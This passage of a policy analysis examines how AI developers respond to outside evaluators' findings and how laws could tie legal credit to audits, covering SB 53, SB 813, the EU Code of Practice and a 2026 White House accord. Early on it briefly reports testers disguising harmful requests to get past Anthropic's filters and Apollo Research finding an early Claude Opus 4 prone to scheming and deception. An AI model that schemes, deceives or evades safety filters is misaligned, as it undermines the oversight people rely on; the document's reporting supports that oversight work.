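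Anthropic gave the two institutes prototypes of its safeguards before deploying them. Government testers found a way to disguise harmful requests so that the filters missed them, and Anthropic restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. This is better than blocking only the example the testers found, because it also covers similar attacks they had not tried.

Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic against releasing it because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic released a later version in May 2025 and reported that it had largely fixed the problem. Anthropic's own staff had noticed similar behaviour at about the same time as Apollo, so Apollo's advice may not have caused the change.

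These examples count against the belief, stated in *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, that no outside evaluation has ever blocked, postponed or constrained a model before deployment, because outside findings have at least changed safeguards. But the companies decided which cases to describe and had an incentive to choose ones that ended well. The examples therefore show that developers can respond to outsiders, but not how often they do.

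They also show a bias in the opposite direction to the one that OpenAI's contracts could cause. If an institute reports a flaw privately and the developer fixes it before release, the institute may see no need to publish the finding, and Casper and colleagues would then have had nothing to count. UK AISI describes itself as a constructive partner that gives developers feedback, so some of its successes will be private.

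A fix also needs checking, preferably by the people who found the flaw. UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release but could not properly run the tests needed "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration", according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public had to rely on OpenAI's own assurances about the version it would use. Transformer praises OpenAI for letting outside evaluators test the model at all, but argues that such testing is of limited use if the evaluators cannot verify the result and the company has no obligation to listen to them.

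### Fixing the flaw and fixing the assessment

When an outsider finds a serious flaw, the developer learns that its system has the flaw and that its own tests missed it. If the developer patches the flaw but changes nothing else, its tests will miss similar flaws in the next model, and it will again depend on the outsider to find them. The outside check has then made the product safer while replacing part of the developer's own risk assessment.

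Suppose a developer claims in its risk report that its filters stop 95% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon, based on 1,000 test prompts that its staff wrote. An outsider finds a way to disguise requests that gets past the filters almost every time, and the developer blocks it. The 95% figure is still unreliable, because none of the 1,000 prompts used that kind of disguise. To correct the assessment, the developer would have to write new tests, estimate the rate again, and check every other conclusion that relied on the old number. It might also have to raise its overall risk rating.

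The Belfer Center researchers looked for mitigations, so their result measures how often developers fixed their systems. METR's reviews of Anthropic mostly led the company to correct its account of the evidence without changing a model. A developer can do well at one and badly at the other. There is no comparable count of how often developers revise their risk assessments after an outside finding.

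Leaving outsiders' findings unfixed is especially harmful when staff already rely on outsiders. In the effort model, 30% of flaws got through when the outsider caught half of them and the developer cut its own catch rate to 40%, assuming the developer fixed everything the outsider found. If it fixes only a quarter of those findings, 52.5% get through (0.6 × 0.875), compared with 20% when the developer worked alone. This could happen in a large company if the testing team expects outsiders to catch its mistakes while a separate product team decides which outside reports to act on.

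A named person inside the company has to be responsible for responding to outside findings. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that safety frameworks sometimes lack both independent audits and clear authority over decisions. Without such a person, a finding can circulate among safety staff who agree with it but have no power to delay a launch.

System cards would be a natural place for developers to report how they act on outside findings. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal, which leaves an average of about two outside evaluations per card. For each of these, a card could state what the outsider found, what the company changed, and how the result affected the company's own risk estimate. OpenAI did part of this for gpt-oss when it recorded which of the reviewers' recommendations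 it had adopted and explained why it rejected the others.

### What a duty to respond could include

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a fuller procedure for private bodies that would verify AI systems. After an adverse finding, the company would send a written account of what it had done and why to the verifier and to the body that supervises the verifier. The verifier would then retest the system as extensively as the problem warranted, to check that the correction works where people use the system and has not caused related problems elsewhere.

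The check for new problems matters because a fix can easily block too much. A filter that blocks a disguised request for a weapon may also block ordinary questions from biology students, and the company may then loosen it. A verifier that retested only the original attack, on the day of the fix, would miss both the blocked questions and the later loosening.

Under the proposal, the company and the supervising body would receive the full report. A business building on the model would receive the findings relevant to its system, but not the developer's trade secrets. Others would get anonymous information about recurring failures across many evaluations. A hospital could then learn that the model it uses had failed a relevant test, which it currently might never hear about. Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center for a similar reason, to pass reports of a flaw to every developer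 it might affect.

If developers answered publicly, readers could also judge whether the answers were adequate. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that short summaries and detailed reports can both include recommendations and the developer's replies, but readers need the detail to tell whether the proposed action addresses the concern. It also warns that an exit clause, like the one in METR's pilot with four companies, can reduce disclosure to a statement that a review occurred. A developer that withdrew would then have no published findings to answer.

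### How other industries follow up

The Belfer Center study compares evaluation organisations with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. Casper and colleagues conclude that AI developers would respond more consistently if there were formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up, as there are in those industries. American bodies in all five sectors provide examples of such mechanisms.

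| Sector | Body | What can follow an adverse finding |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Food and Drug Administration | Inspectors list the problems in writing; the agency can order a recall or suspend a facility's registration |
| Drugs | Food and Drug Administration | The agency can refuse approval and list the deficiencies; the company cannot sell the drug until it resolves them |
| Energy | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Inspectors based at the plant follow up repairs; the commission can order a shutdown |
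| Transport | National Transportation Safety Board | The Department of Transportation must reply in writing to recommendations addressed to it within 90 days |
| Finance | Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls stay private for 12 months, and become public if the firm has not fixed them |

Most of these bodies can impose a penalty or stop an activity, but METR and Apollo Research cannot. The National Transportation Safety Board is a closer comparison because it investigates accidents but cannot order anyone to adopt its recommendations. The Department of Transportation can refuse a recommendation, but it has to give reasons, and the Board publishes whether it considers the response acceptable. An AI evaluator could work the same way without becoming a regulator, as long as the developer had to reply to its recommendations.

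The accounting board gives a firm a year to fix weaknesses and publishes them if it fails to. A similar rule could suit AI developers who worry about publishing weaknesses before they have fixed them. A year would be far too long for a frontier model, which a developer may replace within months, but the deadline could depend on how dangerous the flaw is. Repeated inspections also show whether firms improve, though frontier AI has no equivalent series of reports. Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*, reports better results for the six largest firms in the board's latest annual reports.

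People with strong powers may not use them, as the 737 MAX showed. A duty to respond can also become a formality if the company is allowed to close a finding by describing a plan. Retesting makes that harder because it checks whether the flaw is still there.

Evaluators could ask for some of this in their contracts now. Transluce already has the right to disclose which of its requests OpenAI declined. A similar clause could require a developer to respond publicly to each serious finding by a fixed date, state whether its own risk assessment had changed, and let the evaluator test the fix. A developer that disliked the clause could choose another evaluator, unless other evaluators insisted on it too.

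## Should the law accept an outside audit in place of a developer's own assessment?

Evaluators have to negotiate for terms like these, but legislators can impose them on every developer. A law on outside audits also has to specify what a developer gains by passing one. If passing the audit protects the developer in court, the developer has less reason to look for dangers the auditor didn't ask about.

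### Four legal designs

| Design | What the developer must do | What a favourable outside verdict changes |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Assess its own systems, publish the results and describe any part outsiders played | Nothing in law |
| Compulsory check | Assess its own systems and let an outsider check its work | Nothing, though a bad verdict can lead to penalties |
| Presumption | Obtain a certificate, if it wants the benefit | Courts or regulators assume that it met its duty unless someone shows otherwise |
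| Liability shield | Obtain a certificate, if it wants the benefit | People whom the system harms can recover less from the developer, or nothing |

Under a disclosure law, a developer that hires an outside auditor must still publish its own assessment and is accountable for it, though it may test less because it expects the auditor to catch its mistakes. The main weakness of such a law is that the assessment may be poor and no outsider has to check it. If the law also requires developers to keep the promises in their safety frameworks, their lawyers will probably advise them to promise little.

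The effect of a compulsory outside check on a developer's own work depends on what the outsider examines. In the effort model described earlier, the developer put less effort into its assessment when an outsider searched for the same flaws, and more when an outsider judged that assessment and could penalise poor work. Contracts between developers and evaluators usually lack such a penalty, but a law can provide one.

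If the law presumes that a certified developer took reasonable care, the burden of producing evidence shifts to the person injured by its AI system. That person rarely has the developer's test results and has to prove the case mostly from the developer's own files. A company that relied on its certificate and never tested for a danger will have no record of it, so the injured person will find less evidence there than in the files of a company that tested and found the danger.

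A liability shield protects careful and careless developers equally if they hold the same certificate. A certified developer still has customers and a reputation to lose, but testing beyond what the certifier requires no longer reduces its legal risk.

### Laws that keep the duty with the developer

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is a disclosure law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can report that and still comply.

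An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety protocols. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, lists other California bills that also lost their audit requirements, including ones on companion chatbots and bias in health care. It suggests that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may conduct audits, what standards auditors must apply and how to hold them accountable.

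New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and then amended to follow California's SB 53 closely, is also a disclosure law and does not require an outside audit. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and sets up a state office to oversee them.

From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls. State officials can read the full report, and the public gets a summary. The law also requires developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, so a developer that skipped its own assessment should fail the audit. A developer whose assessment was mediocre might still pass, because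 the auditor checks compliance and does not have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also agree both to evaluate their own models for systemic risks and to have qualified independent evaluators do so. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment, or if it searched early for a suitable evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and could not appoint anyone. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

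Allowing for that uncertainty is sensible, because it makes a missing check a reason for more caution. The exception for similar models is riskier, because the developer initially judges whether two models are similar. If it underestimates the new model, that mistake removes the outside check that might have caught it.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before these systems go on the market, they need a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the act's requirements. In most of the high-risk areas the act lists, the provider carries out this assessment itself. Some systems must instead be assessed by a notified body, the kind of organisation that certified PIP's breast implants. These include AI in certain medical devices, and biometric systems whose providers have not fully applied the EU's technical standards.

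A provider with a notified body's certificate must still manage risk throughout the system's life. The certificate lasts at most five years, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. Authorities can also order a provider to act on a system that complies with the act but still presents a risk, so it would not be enough for a provider to say its system was compliant, as Boeing did of the 737 MAX.

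Under the act, regulators do presume that a high-risk system certified under an official EU cybersecurity scheme meets the act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. This is a narrow use of a certificate, and tests for cybersecurity are much more settled than tests for misalignment.

### Federal bills

Two US federal proposals would require the largest AI developers to be assessed every six months by independent verification organisations (IVOs), which the government would license. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026, and the bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act followed in July. In October, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, the Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft, and the FRONTIER AI Act had been introduced in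 Congress but had not advanced.

The Great American AI Act would require more of assessors than Illinois does. They would judge whether a developer's framework, governance and measures against risk were adequate, as well as whether the developer had complied with the law. That would make it harder for a developer to pass by writing an undemanding framework and following it. Developers would also have to give assessors unredacted documents and access to staff.

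The draft would also shield assessors from liability, since nobody could sue a licensed IVO except for wilful misconduct. Assessors may need some protection, because one lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt them. But a French court held TÜV Rheinland liable for carelessly missing PIP's fraud, whereas under the draft a comparably careless IVO would risk only its licence.

Anthropic has proposed rules that would require each developer to engage an independent evaluator within six months of a law taking effect. The evaluator would receive the developer's unredacted risk report and publish a review of the report's evidence, reasoning and redactions. METR already does something close to this for Anthropic voluntarily. A developer could not satisfy the rule by engaging an evaluator and writing no report, because the evaluator would have nothing to review.

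A draft bill that Anthropic floated in Congress suggests that the government step in only if an evaluation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. So if an evaluator found a developer's assessment inadequate but did not show that a catastrophe was close, that finding would not trigger any action.

Federal action could also weaken the state laws. The Great American AI Act would override some of them. In January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force solely to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers inconsistent with its policy, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*.

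### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 resembles a compulsory check but is voluntary. President Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The companies promised internal controls, monitoring, outside audits and a board committee to consider the reports. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned a committee of about ten people to oversee the effort. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

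The companies and the administration agreed deadlines on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
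| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying |

Each company must also have its own monitoring team, so the auditor does not formally replace anything. But the companies have four weeks to hire an auditor, and the standards for the controls are not due until a month after that. An auditor that starts in January could help improve those standards before staff become committed to them, but it could also end up auditing the company against standards it helped write.

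The published commitments set no date for the auditors to finish. They also do not specify what the audits must cover, how much access auditors get, whether anyone outside the company will read the results, or what happens if the results are bad. Desai's complaint that the accord does not define independence still applies. A company could probably meet the December deadline with an evaluator it already works with, and OpenAI had already presented its pilot with four assessors as fulfilling its commitments.

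### How SB 813 lost its legal credit

California's SB 813 is the clearest example of a legislative proposal to let a certificate protect a developer in court. Under the March 2025 version, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a full defence unless the misconduct was intentional.

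The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) criticises this liability shield. In one example, a company buys certified software for a fleet of self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could not hold either the company or the software developer liable. The analysis adds that companies using certified systems would have a reason not to examine them, since someone who does not know about a danger cannot have caused harm intentionally.

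State senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to replace the shield with a presumption that developers of certified systems had exercised reasonable care. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) shows that the presumption was fairly weak, because a court could set it aside if it found admissible contrary evidence. It also covered only developers, so the owner of the fleet would have lost its protection. The committee still held the bill back in May 2025, according to Plural Policy.

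By January 2026 the bill's main provisions no longer included the presumption. The governor signed a much milder law on 9 September. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state to publish by the start of 2028 its criteria for designating IVOs. The state will therefore approve the assessors but not the AI systems, and it must publish a statement that its criteria do not endorse any system. Developers do not have to hire an IVO.

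In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit of the system to a recognised standard still carries a little legal weight, as it is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. The court can ask what the auditor examined, and an unfavourable audit could presumably help the person suing. This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the original bill, said courts could already do.

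A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from auditing the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance feared they would add to a patchwork of rules.

Connecticut has kept somewhat more legal credit for verified companies. A law passed in May 2026 set up a pilot in which the state can choose up to five IVOs. Companies that these IVOs verify can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases, though its value will depend on how much weight courts give it.

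### The case for legal credit

An audit costs money, takes staff time and may produce a report that a company's opponents can use in court. Without some reward, the developers that most need an audit may be the least likely to ask for one. TechNet, a technology trade association, opposed SB 813 partly because the version without the presumption "lacks clear incentives", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

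Legal credit for audits could also help create a market for them. An assessor won't hire biologists and security experts without customers, and legislators hesitate to require audits while few organisations can do them. Californian trade groups described the supply of AI auditors as virtually non-existent when they opposed AB 1405. If certificates were valuable in court, developers would pay for them and assessors could afford to grow.

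Supporters also value flexibility and predictability. A group of academics and other AI experts argued that independent specialists could update safety standards faster than a traditional government agency. A developer that met those standards would know in advance that it had done enough, instead of waiting years for a court to decide what reasonable care meant. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised this predictability but warned against deciding too early who should certify companies.

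Much of this argument comes from Fathom, which sponsored SB 813. Fathom also hoped to become one of the certifiers, and estimated that only a few organisations would qualify.

### The case against, and some numbers

Opponents reply that developers would do just enough to stay certified, which is why the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis describes the original SB 813 as "setting a ceiling". Certifiers competing for clients would also have a reason to lower their standards. Under the bill, the state could penalize a bad certifier only by withdrawing its designation, and it might hesitate to do so with only a handful of certifiers available.

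The effort model can represent both sides of this argument. Suppose half of developers are careful and catch 80% of dangerous flaws on their own, while the other half are careless and catch 40%. Legal damages make up half of what each developer would lose after an accident, and a certificate removes them. To be certified, a developer must catch a set share of flaws. Certificates are free, and certifiers look only at the developer's work and catch no flaws themselves.

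| Rule | Careless developers miss | Careful developers miss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No certificates | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Shield for catching 60% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Shield for catching 70% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Shield for catching 80% | 60% (they do not apply) | 20% | 40% |
| Shield, but certifiers pass everyone | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| No shield, but the law requires catching 80% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

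The 60% standard shows why supporters want legal credit. A careless developer's total expected cost is 0.32k if it carries on as before, where k is the model's measure of how expensive care is. Meeting the standard would raise this to 0.34k, so the developer would not meet it. With the legal shield, the cost falls to 0.26k, so the developer applies and catches more flaws. But careful developers also take the shield, and their catch rate falls from 80% to 60%. The average catch rate does not change, and people harmed by certified systems lose their right to damages.

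A 70% standard does better because it is about as strict as careless developers will accept. Legislators would need to know roughly how strict a standard those developers would accept, and certifiers would have to measure how well each developer assessed its own systems. If certifiers could not measure this and passed everyone, the shield would be much worse than having no certificates. Frontier AI is closer to this situation, since assessors have no agreed standard and no long record of their accuracy.

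A properly enforced legal audit requirement does best in the table because it raises careless developers' standards without rewarding careful ones for doing less. As supporters of legal credit for audits can point out, a requirement also depends on competent auditors. But if the auditors under a compulsory scheme are poor, the developer wastes some money and may rely on them too much, yet still has to pay for the harm it causes. That gives it a reason to take care, which a liability shield would remove.

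Supporters could also argue that damages do little to deter the very worst accidents, since no company could pay for them. A liability shield would then remove little deterrence, but the prospect of earning it would also give developers less reason to guard against those accidents. The shield would matter more for harms that a developer could afford to pay for, such as a fatal mistake by an AI medical assistant.

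In American law, a regulator's approval of a medical product sometimes protects its maker from lawsuits and sometimes does not. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that the Food and Drug Administration's full approval of a medical device bars many claims for damages under state law. In 2009 it let a patient sue a drug maker even though the agency had approved the drug's warning label. The protection for devices applies only after review by a government agency that can demand clinical data and withdraw its approval. The certificates in the original SB 813 would have given broader protection based on a private body's judgment.

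### Credit for the developer's own work

Legislators who still want to offer developers a legal benefit could tie it to the developer's own assessment. Since 2018, for example, Ohio has given companies a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if they maintain a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably follows a recognised standard. An outside certificate is at most evidence that the programme exists and works.

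An AI law could give credit only to a developer that had assessed the kind of danger that caused the harm, told its auditor everything relevant it knew, and reassessed the system after each significant change. A company that found a danger, disclosed it and fixed it would then be better off in court than one that never looked for it. The credit could reduce damages without eliminating them, so that developers would still have a financial reason to test more carefully.

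Developers may have enough reason to seek audits without being offered legal protection in return. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis suggests that certification could be worth having for the trust it earns from customers and government buyers alone. If a state bought AI systems only from developers with both a published risk assessment and an independent review of it, companies would have a reason to get audited, and people harmed by those systems would keep their right to sue.
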